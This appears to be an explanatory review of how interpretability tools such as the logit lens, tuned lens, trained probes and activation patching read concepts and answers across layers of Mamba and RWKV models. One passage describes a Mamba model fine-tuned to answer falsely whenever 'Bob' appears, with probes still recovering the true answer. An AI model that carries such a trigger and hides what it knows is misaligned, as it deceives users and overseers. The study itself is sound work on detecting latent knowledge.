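# When Concepts and Answers Appear Across the Layers of State-Space and Other Non-Attention Language Models

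## How recurrent language models compute and where they can be read

Recurrent language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text using a fixed-size memory of what came before. Most language models in use are transformers, which instead keep a record of every earlier piece and draw on it through a mechanism called attention. The best-known recurrent families are Mamba, a family of state-space models, and RWKV. All of these models build a prediction over a stack of layers, often several dozen. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, try to find the layer at which an answer, or a concept the model needs to reach it, first appears. They developed most of their methods on transformers, and whether those methods also work on recurrent models depends on how these models move information along the text.

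### From token to prediction

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the transformer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to use an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on teaching interpretability to non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector (2,560 numbers in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba), and the layers then revise that vector one after another. No layer replaces the vector outright. Each one computes a correction and adds it, which Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes as

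h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_l is the vector after layer l. This vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token. The model makes a prediction at every position of the prompt, but a chat user sees only the predictions for tokens that follow the prompt.

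The vector has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding at an earlier layer, which is how the logit lens works. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, point out that the method needs only this additive structure, with a normalisation at the input of each block, and that modern recurrent models have it too.

The formula leaves out how block_l gets information from the rest of the text. If the block received only the vector at its own position, the model would process every token in isolation. The architectures differ in how they bring in this information.

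### The recurrent state

Attention compares the current position with every earlier one and mixes in their contents according to the resulting scores. The model therefore has to store vectors for every token so far, and its memory use grows with the text. Gu and Dao (2023) observe in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

A recurrent layer does compress. It keeps a state s of fixed size and updates it once per token. In the notation of Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, a study of where Mamba models hold concepts, the update and the output are

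s_t = A_t s_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

The layer computes x_t, its input at token t, from the residual stream. A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B_t determines how the new input enters the state, and C_t determines what the layer reads out of it. D_t passes some of the input directly to the output, y_t. After further processing, the layer adds y_t to the residual stream. Every layer has its own state, so a 64-layer Mamba carries 64 states from token to token.

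A state with a single number is enough to see the behaviour. Take B = C = 1 and D = 0, start with an empty state, and let the input be 1 at token 1 and 0 from then on. With A = 0.9 the state is 1 at token 1, 0.9 at token 2 and 0.81 at token 3. At token 11, ten tokens after the write, it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. Values of A closer to 1 preserve it much longer:

| A | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 100 tokens |
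|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In real text, more inputs follow the first. Suppose that A is 0.9 and a second input of 1 arrives at token 6. At token 11 the state is 0.35 + 0.59 = 0.94, and we can't tell from that number alone how much each token contributed. Real states have thousands of coordinates, and B_t can write different items along different directions, so the items overlap only partially. But because the state has a fixed size, the items must eventually interfere with each other as the text gets longer.

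The same toy case shows why the state should be read separately from the layer's output. If the only write is again at token 1, and C is 0 only at token 11, the state still holds 0.35 at token 11, but the layer outputs 0 and so adds none of that value to the residual stream. At token 12, C is back at 1 and the output is 0.31.

### Mamba and its successors

Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every token. Gu and Dao call their version "selective" because B, C and a step size Δ depend on the current input. The matrix A stays fixed, but it acts only through the product ΔA. At each token, the model multiplies the old state by exp(Δ_t A), which lies between 0 and 1 because A is negative. With A = −1, a step of 0.105 gives the decay of 0.9 from the example above, a step of 0.001 gives 0.999, and a step of 3 gives 0.05. The model therefore mostly replaces the old state with the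 current token when Δ is large, and leaves the state nearly unchanged when Δ is small, which is useful for filler words like "um".

Gu and Dao compared the selective layer with the older fixed layer on a copying task in which the relevant tokens sit at random distances among irrelevant ones. In the same plain architecture, the fixed layer reached 18.3% accuracy and the selective layer 97.0%. It follows that how long a Mamba layer's state retains an item depends on the tokens that come after it, rather than on a single cutoff distance.

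Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, set out the rest of the layer step by step:

- One matrix projects the residual vector to twice its width. A short convolution then blends in the last few tokens, and the result goes through the selective recurrence.
- A second matrix projects the same residual vector into a gate, which multiplies the output of the recurrence number by number.
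- A third matrix brings the product back to the original width, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

A transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, or MLP, as well as attention. The MLP processes each token separately. Mamba has no MLPs, and Gu and Dao stack two Mamba blocks to match the parameters of one transformer layer, so the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has 64 layers while Pythia, a transformer of the same size, has 32. This matters when comparing the depth at which a concept appears, because layer 20 is less than a third of the way up Mamba but nearly two thirds of the way up Pythia. Fractions of total depth are a fairer measure, though still a rough one, because a single layer does a different amount of computation in each model.

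Mamba-2 simplified the recurrence. In the original Mamba, every channel (one coordinate of the layer's widened vector) has its own dynamics. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) groups the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and gives each head a single decay number per token. It also computes the recurrence's parameters in parallel at the start of the block and adds a normalisation before the block's output. The simpler decay makes the model slightly less expressive, but the core computation runs two to eight times faster and the state can be eight times larger or more. The larger state matters most to a researcher who wants to read it, since a head with 64 channels and 64 state numbers per channel holds 4,096 numbers.

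*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) restores some expressive power. Its update mixes the current input with the previous token's input inside the recurrence. The state becomes complex-valued, so an update can rotate pairs of coordinates as well as shrink them. An optional multi-input, multi-output version does more arithmetic per token without enlarging the state. Rotation matters for tasks like parity, which is determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Rotating by a half-turn for every 1 solves the task, which shrinking alone cannot do. On a scale where guessing scores near 0, Mamba-3 scores 100 on parity and Mamba-2 scores 0.9.

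Mamba-3 also drops the short convolution, which researchers had thought essential for recurrent models. In a pure Mamba-3 model, information therefore passes between tokens only through the recurrence. Adding the convolution back made predictions marginally worse (perplexity rose from 15.72 to 15.85). Mamba-3 alternates recurrent blocks with MLP blocks, as a transformer alternates attention with MLPs, so its layers are again not the same unit as Mamba-1's.

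### RWKV

An RWKV layer has two parts, which *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) calls time-mixing and channel-mixing. Their roles are more explicitly separated than those of the parts of a Mamba layer.

Time-mixing brings in the earlier text by taking, for each channel, a weighted average of values from all the tokens so far. A token's weight rises with a "key" that the layer computes from that token, and falls with distance at a rate learned in training. The current token gets a separate weight. The layer computes the average token by token using two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, which make up the recurrent state. A gate, the "receptance" in the model's full name, then scales how much of the average reaches the residual stream. In this version, RWKV-4, the decay rate is the same for every text. Unlike in Mamba, a token therefore cannot make earlier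 tokens fade faster, although its key still affects how much weight it gets in the average.

Channel-mixing keeps no running sum. It is a gated feed-forward network, and Paulo and colleagues compare its role to that of the MLP in a transformer. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) similarly describes time-mixing as relating tokens to one another and channel-mixing as working within the feature dimension. This division is not quite complete, because both parts take as input a blend of the current token's vector and the previous one's, which Peng and colleagues call token shift. Each shift reaches back only one token, but the shifts add up across the model. A 24-layer model has 48 such parts, so information could in principle travel 48 tokens without entering a running sum. Many test prompts are shorter than that, so researchers using short prompts cannot assume that information from an earlier token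 came through the state. The same caution applies to Mamba, whose convolutions stack in the same way.

The state in RWKV-4 is a vector, while RWKV-5 keeps a matrix for each of several heads. *Eagle and Finch* (2024), the paper on versions 5 and 6, combines these matrix states with a "dynamic recurrence", in which the decay can vary with the input, much as in Mamba.

### What counts as non-attention

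Paulo and colleagues use a practical definition in which a model is recurrent if it can generate text with constant memory and in time proportional to the text's length. Mamba and RWKV meet this definition, but StripedHyena, which combines some attention blocks with other sequence layers, does not, and they left it out of their experiments.

The definition has to be practical because the mathematics does not cleanly separate recurrence from attention. Dao and Gu prove that Mamba-2's recurrence equals a form of attention without the softmax (the step that turns scores into proportions) and with a mask that reduces the weight of older tokens. The recurrence differs from standard attention in what it stores, keeping a state of fixed size instead of a history that grows with the text.

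Hybrid models, which put a few attention layers among many recurrent ones, can extract facts better than models with only one type of layer. Lahoti and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models on SWDE, which tests how well a model extracts facts from semi-structured documents. A transformer scored 48.9, pure Mamba-3 scored 28.5, and a hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers to each attention layer scored 58.5. Lahoti and colleagues expect recurrent layers to be used mainly in such hybrids.

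A hybrid model is a poor test of what a recurrent state carries. Wang and Reid include one, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, but only as a control. They read its residual stream and its Mamba-2 states but not the store of earlier tokens that its attention layers use. A concept missing from both readouts may still be in that store, and when the model answers correctly, attention may have retrieved the crucial word directly. Hybrids are useful for comparison, but conclusions about recurrence have to rest on the pure models. These are small by current standards. The main Mamba experiments use models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest RWKV-4 model has 14 billion.

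### Two places to read

One prompt that Wang and Reid use is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", and the answer is Canada. To answer, the model has to work out where the Space Needle is. Wang and Reid take "Seattle", which does not appear in the prompt, as the intermediate concept.

Suppose the model computes this at the word "Needle" and uses it several tokens later. In a transformer, later positions can read what the attention layers stored for "Needle", and a researcher knows which stored vector belongs to which token. A recurrent model has no such store, so although a researcher can record the residual vector at "Needle", the model cannot go back to it. Information from "Needle" reaches later positions only through the recurrent state, apart from the little that passes through Mamba's short convolution or RWKV's token shift.

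Each layer therefore has two places to read at any moment: the residual stream, which belongs to the current token, and the recurrent state, which is a compressed summary of everything up to that token. Wang and Reid caution against treating these as separate memories. Every layer writes from the residual stream into its state and back, so a concept can be in both, or in only one for a while.

The state is also harder to read than the residual vector. The unembedding can be applied to a residual vector at any layer because the lengths match, but a layer's state has a different shape, and its coordinates have no fixed relation to the vocabulary. Reading the state requires a map from it to the final layer's residual coordinates, such as the Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid build from average derivatives.

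### Readable, output and used

"The model has the answer at layer 30" can mean that some readout recovers the answer from the activations at that layer, that the answer is the model's final output, or that later layers use what is at layer 30. Any of these can be true without the others.

A model's activations can contain readable information that never appears in its output. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Classifiers trained on the model's activations in other prompts still picked out the correct answer while the model gave the wrong one. Whether information is readable also depends on the method used, so failing to read it is only weak evidence that it is absent. Billa describes information that is "present but not output-aligned", meaning that the activation holds it in a form that the unembedding does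 not turn into the right token, though a trained decoder may recover it.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information on which the model does rely may never rank first at all. Settling the matter takes an intervention, and most experiments use one of these:

- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes.
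- Ablation removes an activation, or one component of it, to see whether the output depends on it.
- Steering adds or exchanges a direction in an activation in order to push the output towards a chosen concept or behaviour.

An example from *PatchLens* shows how a readout and an intervention can disagree. A transformer completes the target prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When Lincroft and colleagues copied in the layer-20 activation from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion changed to "Paris". But the logit lens at that activation ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third, so the top token alone would not have predicted the new completion.

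A positive result of this kind shows that the activation was enough to change the answer in that prompt. A negative result is weaker evidence, especially in a recurrent model. If patching the residual stream at one position has no effect, the model may not use the concept, or the state may already have carried it past that position. Edits to the state raise a different problem because they persist. In the one-number example with A = 0.9, adding 1 to the state at token 1 still shifts it by 0.35 at token 11, so an edit at a single token affects every later token until it fades.

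## When answers become readable through the model's own output layer

The logit lens is the simplest way to read an intermediate layer, because it uses only parts that the model already has. It follows from the formula for the residual stream, by which the vector after the last layer, L, is the vector after any earlier layer l plus all the corrections that come later:

h_L = h_l + block_(l+1)(h_l) + ... + block_L(h_(L-1))

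With W_U standing for the unembedding, the model's scores for the next token are

scores = W_U · Norm(h_L)

Paulo and colleagues derive the logit lens by setting every correction after layer l to zero, which leaves

lens scores at layer l = W_U · Norm(h_l)

The lens scores at a given layer are the scores the model would give if it had no further layers. In the early layers they can be far from the final scores, because the lens skips nearly all of the model's computation. At layer L, the final layer, the lens gives the model's actual output.

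### A three-token example

Suppose a model has three layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, "of", "France" and "Spain". Its residual vector has three numbers, which the unembedding uses directly as the tokens' scores. When the prompt is "Paris is the capital of", the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of "of" and changes as follows.

| After layer | "of" | "France" | "Spain" | Top token |
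|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | of |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | of |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Spain |
| 3 (output) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | France |

The table leaves out the normalisation, which in this model divides all three numbers by the same positive factor and so cannot change their order.

Lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the top token at a given layer is the correct answer. Billa, who uses it to predict where steering will work, writes it as

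A_lin(l) = (prompts whose top token at layer l is correct) / (all prompts)

The measure needs answers that are a single token, since the lens ranks tokens one at a time.

On the prompt above, the lens is wrong after layers 0, 1 and 2 and right after layer 3, even though the score of "France" has been rising since layer 1. If every prompt behaved this way, lens accuracy would stay at 0 through layer 2 and then jump to 1. Lens accuracy can therefore rise sharply even when the answer builds up gradually, and seeing the build-up requires tracking the answer's score or rank as well.

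### Mamba and RWKV

Billa measured lens accuracy on Mamba-1.4B, which has 48 layers, and on RWKV-1.6B, a version-6 model with 24. The prompts come from five families, some of which mix several kinds of question. Geography, for instance, covers capitals, continents ("Japan is located in") and languages ("In Germany, people speak"). Layer numbers start at 0, so Mamba's last layer is 47 and RWKV's is 23.

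| Family | Example | Answer | Mamba peak | RWKV peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | Thursday | 0.770 (layer 46) | 0.750 (layer 22) |
| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | small | 0.550 (layer 46) | 0.670 (layer 22) |
| Word transformation | "The opposite of hot is" | cold | 0.515 (layer 46) | 0.545 (layer 22) |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | France | 0.505 (layer 35) | 0.710 (layer 21) |
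| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | 7 | 0 | 0 |

According to Billa, both models show the pattern familiar from transformers: lens accuracy is zero for the first 70–80% of the layers, rises sharply in the last quarter, and drops at the final layer. However, the results given for Mamba and RWKV are peaks rather than layer-by-layer values, and a peak is weak evidence of where the rise begins. If accuracy climbs early and then levels off, its maximum can fall anywhere on the plateau.

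Geography on Mamba does not fit the description, because its lens accuracy peaks at layer 35, the 36th of 48, just before the last quarter begins. If accuracy stayed at zero for the first 70% of the layers, it would have only about two layers in which to rise to its peak. It could not stay at zero for the first 80%, since those layers include the peak. There is no sign that recurrence is responsible, since geography also peaks early, at layer 25, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two transformers with 32 layers. The other four families peak between layers 29 and 31 on those models.

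The zeros for arithmetic are also doubtful. Billa takes them to mean that the ability is "genuinely absent", because the final outputs of Mamba and RWKV are also wrong on every prompt. But a model that guessed digits would sometimes be right, so a score of exactly zero could also come from a scoring error. This happened with Mistral, whose tokenizer splits a digit into a space marker and the digit. The scoring code compared the model's prediction with the space marker, and once Billa corrected this, Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic was 64.5%. It is unknown whether Mamba and RWKV were affected by a similar error, so their zeros are weak evidence about what they can do.

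Billa reports onset layers for Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer transformer, using a threshold of 10%. They range from layer 17 for analogy to layer 22 for geography, roughly 70% to 90% of the way up. On arithmetic, lens accuracy rises steeply, from 0.004 at layer 20 to 0.686 at layer 23.

Mamba and RWKV may have similar onsets. To establish that, one would need the full curves.

### The drop at the final layer

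At the last layer, the lens formula and the output formula are the same, so lens accuracy there must equal the model's own accuracy. If it is lower, the lens either received a different vector from the one the model sends to the unembedding or processed it differently. On geography, Gemma answers 60.1% of the prompts correctly, but its lens accuracy at the last layer is only 28%.

Billa blames a mismatch in normalisation. The model learned its final normalisation for the last layer's output, and the logit lens also applies it to vectors from earlier layers, which can differ in scale and distribution. This is a weakness of the lens in the middle of a model, but it cannot explain an error at the last layer, where the normalisation receives the vectors it was learned for.

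The evidence for the mismatch comes from the tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a trained correction. On a Qwen model, the correction raised lens accuracy for geography at the last layer from 0.002 to 0.576. On Gemma, it did not remove the drop, and Billa infers that Gemma's final layer has "a genuinely different representation structure". But a trained correction can repair many kinds of fault in its input, so we cannot tell from the recovery on Qwen which fault was there. The comparison included tuned lenses for Pythia, Qwen and Gemma, but not for either of the two recurrent models.

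A simpler candidate is that the measurement normalised the last vector twice. The root-mean-square normalisation that Mamba uses does two things to each coordinate i:

Norm(h)_i = g_i · h_i / rms(h)

RMSNorm divides each coordinate h_i of the hidden state by rms(h), the square root of the mean squared coordinate, which is the same for every coordinate. It then multiplies the result by g_i, a weight learned for that coordinate. Applying RMSNorm a second time multiplies by g_i again, so the output is proportional to g_i² · h_i. If the weights differ, this can change which token ranks first.

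In the toy model, suppose the "Spain" coordinate has a weight of 1.4 and the other two have a weight of 1. Ignoring the common factor, one normalisation after layer 3 gives "France" 1.2 and "Spain" 1.12, so the model outputs "France". A second normalisation raises "Spain" to 1.57 and leaves "France" at 1.2, so the lens reads "Spain" at the final layer.

*modeling mamba*, a copy of the Mamba code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, can return a list of the model's intermediate vectors. The list holds the output of each block, followed by one more entry that has already gone through the final normalisation. This entry is easy to mistake for the raw output of the last block, and applying the lens to it normalises it a second time.

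The same code's documentation also wrongly says that the list starts with the token's embedding, which the code never stores. For a 48-layer Mamba, the documented list and the actual one both have 49 entries, so checking the length won't reveal the error. A researcher who skips the first entry, thinking it is the embedding, will label every vector one layer too low. The output of the last block becomes "layer 46", and the vector that is already normalised becomes "layer 47".

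The published numbers fit this account closely. For the three Mamba families that peak at layer 46 and the three RWKV families that peak at layer 22, lens accuracy at the peak equals the model's output accuracy to the last digit reported. If those layers were really second-to-last, the last layer would have to leave the score unchanged in all six cases. The account is still an inference from the numbers and from a copy of the library, and confirming it would require Billa's own scripts.

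If this explanation is right, the final-layer drop on Mamba and RWKV is a labelling and normalisation error. The six peaks would then be the models' final outputs and carry no information about intermediate layers. Mamba's geography peak would move up by one, to layer 36, which is the first layer of the last quarter. Because eleven layers come after it, this peak would be the best evidence in the Mamba results that answers become readable well before the output.

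### Why early Mamba layers decode the current token

Mamba uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings). Paulo and colleagues found that, as a result, a lens on the earliest layers returns the token the model has just read.

The model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, with one row per token. It looks up the current token's row to get the starting vector h_0, and the lens then scores every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its row with the normalised h_0. Apart from the effect of the normalisation weights, the current token's score is the dot product of its row with itself, which is the square of the row's length. Another token can score higher only if its row is longer and points in a similar direction. So the current token usually ranks first until the layers have added enough to outweigh it or have cancelled it, as in the toy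 model, where "of" falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

Paulo and colleagues compared the logit lens on Mamba and RWKV-4 by perplexity, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit the text that follows. The RWKV-4 model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The two had similar perplexities in the later layers, but Mamba's was much higher in the early layers. A lens that keeps returning the current token makes confident and mostly wrong predictions, because the next token is seldom a repeat of the current one.

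Tied embeddings can make an onset estimate too late or too early. The estimate tends to be too late when the answer differs from the last token of the prompt. For example, the answer could rank second behind "of" for ten layers, and lens accuracy would be zero at all of them. The example prompts in Billa's five families are all of this type, ending in words or symbols such as "of", "is" and a comma. The estimate is too early when the answer repeats the last token, because the lens gives the right answer before the first layer has run.

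Mamba and a model with separate input and output matrices are therefore not quite comparable, even with the same threshold. One remedy is to leave the current token out of the ranking. Another is to track the answer's rank, which shows changes even when the answer is not in first place.

### Ranks in a compressed Mamba-2

Shinde (2026), in *Density Field State Space Models*, tracked the ranks of answers in a compressed 48-layer Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters. Shinde trained it to imitate the uncompressed original (distillation) while reducing most of its weights to one bit each and adding a small correction at higher precision. The compressed model uses about a tenth of the original's memory and, like Mamba-1, has tied embeddings.

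Compression made the model much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 14.3 to 49.2. This means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely tokens instead of 14. The compressed model rarely ranks the correct answer first. Compression only partly explains this, because the original does not put the right city first on questions about capitals either. The layer-by-layer readings come only from the compressed copy, so it is unknown whether the original Mamba-2 would give the same ones. Shinde also acknowledges not having verified them on other sizes, other architectures or models trained from scratch.

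For the prompt "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" changes with depth as follows:

| Layers | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | gets worse than at the start |
| 15–31 | improves rapidly |
| 35–47 | stays between 2 and 5 |

The vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so a rank of 5 means the model has narrowed the answer down a great deal. Under lens accuracy, however, the prompt would count as a failure at every layer because "Paris" never ranks first.

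Of the prompts Shinde tracked, only "Two plus two equals" has an answer that reaches first place, at layer 31. This makes the zeros for arithmetic on Mamba-1.4B look a little stranger, since a heavily compressed model of similar size gets a sum written in words right. But the phrase is so common that the model could have memorised it.

Shinde divides the model's processing into three phases: identifying the question type (layers 0–3), retrieving the fact (layers 25–35), and preparing the output (layers 36–47). The division rests mostly on how strongly the residual vectors cluster by category. For 38 prompts in six categories, Shinde compared the average similarity of vectors within a category with that between categories. The gap was largest at layer 3, at 0.31, and peaked again in the retrieval phase, where swapping activations between prompts also changed the preferred answer. It then fell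 from 0.22 to 0.10 in the output phase.

The boundaries between phases are less firm than this suggests. Layers 4–24, nearly half the model, belong to no phase. The rank of "Paris" is already improving at layer 15, ten layers before retrieval is supposed to begin. Shinde describes the category structure as dissolving in the output phase, and the vectors do become more alike as they approach the output, but a simple classifier still identifies the category of every prompt correctly at layer 47.

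### Directions that the unembedding cannot name

The same classifier shows a sharper contrast between layers. It assigns each prompt to the category with the nearest mean vector, leaving that prompt out when computing the means. At layer 3, it is right 94% of the time. Shinde then subtracted the mean of all prompts from each category's mean to get a direction for that category, and passed the direction through the unembedding to see which tokens scored highest.

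| Category | Top tokens at layer 3 | Top tokens at layer 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "acerb", "PDATE" | "located", "situated" |
| Languages | "anium", "fect" | "English", "languages" |
| Writers | "ismic", "blind" | "author", "writer" |
| Colours | "FUNC", "bestos" | "blue", "color" |

Shinde concludes that the early layers represent the type of question in an abstract space with no connection to the vocabulary, and that the model later translates this representation into a space that the unembedding can decode. If so, a logit lens would miss a concept that the model has already computed by layer 3.

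A plainer explanation comes from the same experiments. Across a larger set of 445 prompts in 19 categories, the clustering at layer 2 followed the prompts' wording more than their subject. Questions about continents, which share a single sentence template, had a similarity gap of 0.554. Questions about physics, which vary in wording, had a gap of −0.066, so they were no more like each other than like the other prompts. Shinde therefore calls the early classification syntactic rather than semantic. If the classifier at layer 3 is recognising sentence templates, the direction for "capitals" may just represent a pattern of words, and we should not expect the unembedding to turn it into a word about capitals.

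Some of the readable tokens at layer 33 may reflect the continuation the model expects, which the unembedding is meant to decode, rather than a stored concept of what the question is about. "Located" only loosely labels the category of capitals, but it is a very natural next word after "The capital of France is". "Blue" and "green" could likewise be candidate answers to questions about colours. The tokens for writers are harder to explain this way if the prompts ask for a name.

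At layer 1, the tokens that Shinde lists include "is", the last word of the prompts about capitals, but by layer 3 it is no longer among them. The current token therefore seems to lose the top rank within a few layers in this model. If Mamba-1.4B behaves similarly, tied embeddings would distort the readings from the early layers but could not explain answers that become readable only after layer 30.

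## What trained decoders find at each layer

The unembedding turned Shinde's category directions at layer 3 into gibberish, but a simple classifier could sort the same prompts by category. To train a decoder, the researcher collects activations with known labels and fits a function that predicts the labels from the activations, so the decoder can recover information that does not lie along directions the unembedding uses.

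A trained decoder can do part of the task itself. For example, in the prompt "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," an early layer's vector at the last comma might record only that the last day was Wednesday. A decoder trained on many such prompts can learn which day follows each of the seven and output "Thursday" every time, even though the model has not yet computed the next day. A high score therefore shows that the activation contains enough information to get the answer, but not that the model has already computed it.

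Several controls reduce this risk:

- Train the decoder to match the model's own output instead of the correct answers.
- Make the decoder too small to learn the task.
- Test it on items and wordings that were absent from its training set.
- Compare its score with that of the same decoder trained on shuffled labels, or with always guessing the commonest label.
- Remove the directions that the decoder relies on and check whether the model's output changes.

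### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, built a decoder that learns only from the model's own output. It is a logit lens with one extra step, an affine map that has its own matrix A_l and vector b_l for each layer:

tuned lens scores at layer l = W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The logit lens sets the corrections from all later layers to zero, but their average may be far from zero. The term b_l can represent that average. The matrix A_l accounts for drift, where the same feature can lie along different directions at different layers.

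In the three-token example from the previous section, the vector after layer 2 was (0.5, 0.6, 0.8) for "of", "France" and "Spain", so the logit lens predicted "Spain". Suppose that layer 3 always lowers "of" by 0.3 and doubles "France". A tuned lens can learn both changes and apply them to the layer-2 vector. The result is (0.2, 1.2, 0.8), the same as the final vector, so the tuned lens predicts "France" one layer early.

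To train the map, Belrose and colleagues minimise the average over many text positions of

KL = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q_l(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the model finally gives to token v and q_l(v) is the lens's probability at layer l. The sum is zero only when the two distributions match. Because p comes from the model, the lens gains nothing by learning facts that the model lacks.

A tuned lens can still learn to skip ahead, as it did in the toy example, where layer 3 had to double the score. The extreme case is h_0, which contains only the current token. A tuned lens at h_0 could learn that "Angeles" usually follows "Los", and would then decode "Angeles" before any layer had run.

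Belrose and colleagues therefore added a causal check, which they ran on transformers. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens and removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

### Tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues appear to have been the first to train tuned lenses on recurrent language models. They used Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV-4 model with 3 billion, and followed the procedure used for transformers as closely as they could. All four models had been trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and the lenses were trained on part of its validation set.

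The transformer results carried over to both recurrent families. The tuned lens's perplexity fell steadily with depth and was well below the logit lens's at every layer, so an affine map recovers a good deal of predictive information that the unembedding alone does not.

Perplexity, though, is an average over all the tokens in ordinary text, many of which are easy to predict from the previous word. It could fall smoothly across the layers even if a factual answer appears abruptly in the last few. Finding the layer where an answer appears would require running these lenses on prompts like Billa's, which Paulo and colleagues did not do.

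At every model size, Mamba's tuned lens also did worse than those of RWKV-4 and Pythia at the same fraction of depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect that Mamba's tied embeddings are the cause, and they show a 130-million-parameter Mamba on which the tuned lens still returns input tokens in the early layers. This is a little odd, because the training objective heavily penalises such predictions, and a lens that ignored the activation and always predicted common words should do better.

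Part of Mamba's high perplexity at early layers may come from how the lens is initialized rather than from the model. Belrose and colleagues start each A_l as the identity, which makes the lens a logit lens, and train for only 250 steps. On a model with tied embeddings, the lens therefore starts out returning the current token, and 250 steps may be too few to change that. Training for longer would settle the question and take little compute.

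### Early detection and late readability

Billa used a stronger decoder on the transformer Gemma-2-2B. This decoder is a small MLP, with one hidden layer of 512 units, that computes a correction to the residual vector before the final normalisation and unembedding. Unlike the tuned lens, it learns from the correct answers, using 80% of the prompts in each family. Billa compared the first layer at which the decoder finds the correct answer for more than half of the prompts with the first layer at which lens accuracy passes 10%.

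| Family | Probe above 50% | Logit lens above 10% | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | layer 1 | layer 19 | 18 |
| Geography | layer 7 | layer 22 | 15 |
| Arithmetic | layer 11 | layer 21 | 10 |
| Word transformation | layer 19 | layer 18 | −1 |
| Analogy | layer 20 | layer 17 | −3 |

Billa calls this the crystallization gap. On this account, the model holds the answer early in a nonlinear form and only later converts it into one that the unembedding can decode.

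For sequences I think the simpler account is at least as likely, namely that the probe learned the task.

Billa's examples are days, months and letters. If those are the only kinds, the 433 prompts draw on at most 45 items, so nearly every item in the held-out prompts also occurs in the training prompts. Once an early attention layer has copied the last item to the final comma, a probe with 2.4 million parameters only needs to memorise which item follows each one.

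On the geography prompts, the probe reaches 100% accuracy at its best layer, while Gemma itself answers only 60.1% correctly. Gemma may hold many answers that it fails to output. The gap may also arise because Billa's formula for probe accuracy averages over all the prompts in a family, including the 80% used to train the probe. If Billa computed accuracy this way, most of the score comes from prompts the probe had memorised.

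The negative gaps mean little because the probe's threshold is 50% and the lens's is only 10%, so a probe can beat the lens at every layer and still pass its threshold later. Billa also writes that the probe exceeds 0.7 at layer 15 in all five families. That cannot be right for word transformation and analogy, where the probe's best scores at any layer are 0.647 and 0.629. The evidence for a long gap therefore comes from the other three families.

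On Gemma, a tuned lens made answers readable two to five layers earlier but did not close the gap with the MLP. Billa takes the remaining gap as evidence of nonlinear encoding. However, the tuned lens was trained on general text to match the model's output, while the MLP was trained on the test families to give correct answers, so the gap could also come from these differences in training. Training a linear map on the same prompts and answers as the MLP would give a fairer comparison.

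Billa trained a logistic regression classifier that scored above 93% at every layer in all five families. It seems to have separated prompts with one chosen answer from the rest. In the sequence family that answer was "November", which is correct for only 10 of the 433 prompts, so always guessing "not November" would score 98%. Without a comparison to that baseline, 93% accuracy is little evidence of what the layers contain.

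Billa ran only the logit lens on Mamba and RWKV, so the 18-layer gap is a result about one transformer. Neither Paulo and colleagues nor Shinde made the same measurement on a recurrent model. The controls would matter even more if the experiment were repeated on Mamba, because its short convolution carries information from the last few tokens to the final position in the first layer.

### Categories and sentence templates

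The closest recurrent counterpart is Shinde's classifier on the compressed Mamba-2, which identifies the type of question, not its answer. Its only trained weights are one average vector per category, so it has little room to learn a complicated task. Its accuracy is 84% at layer 1, 94% at layers 3 and 15, and 100% at layer 27, where the unembedding begins to give sensible words such as "located". The classifier can therefore detect the question type more than 20 layers before the unembedding gives readable output.

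All of Shinde's scores are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test set of 50 prompts. In that case, the rise from layer 3 to layer 27 is a difference of three prompts.

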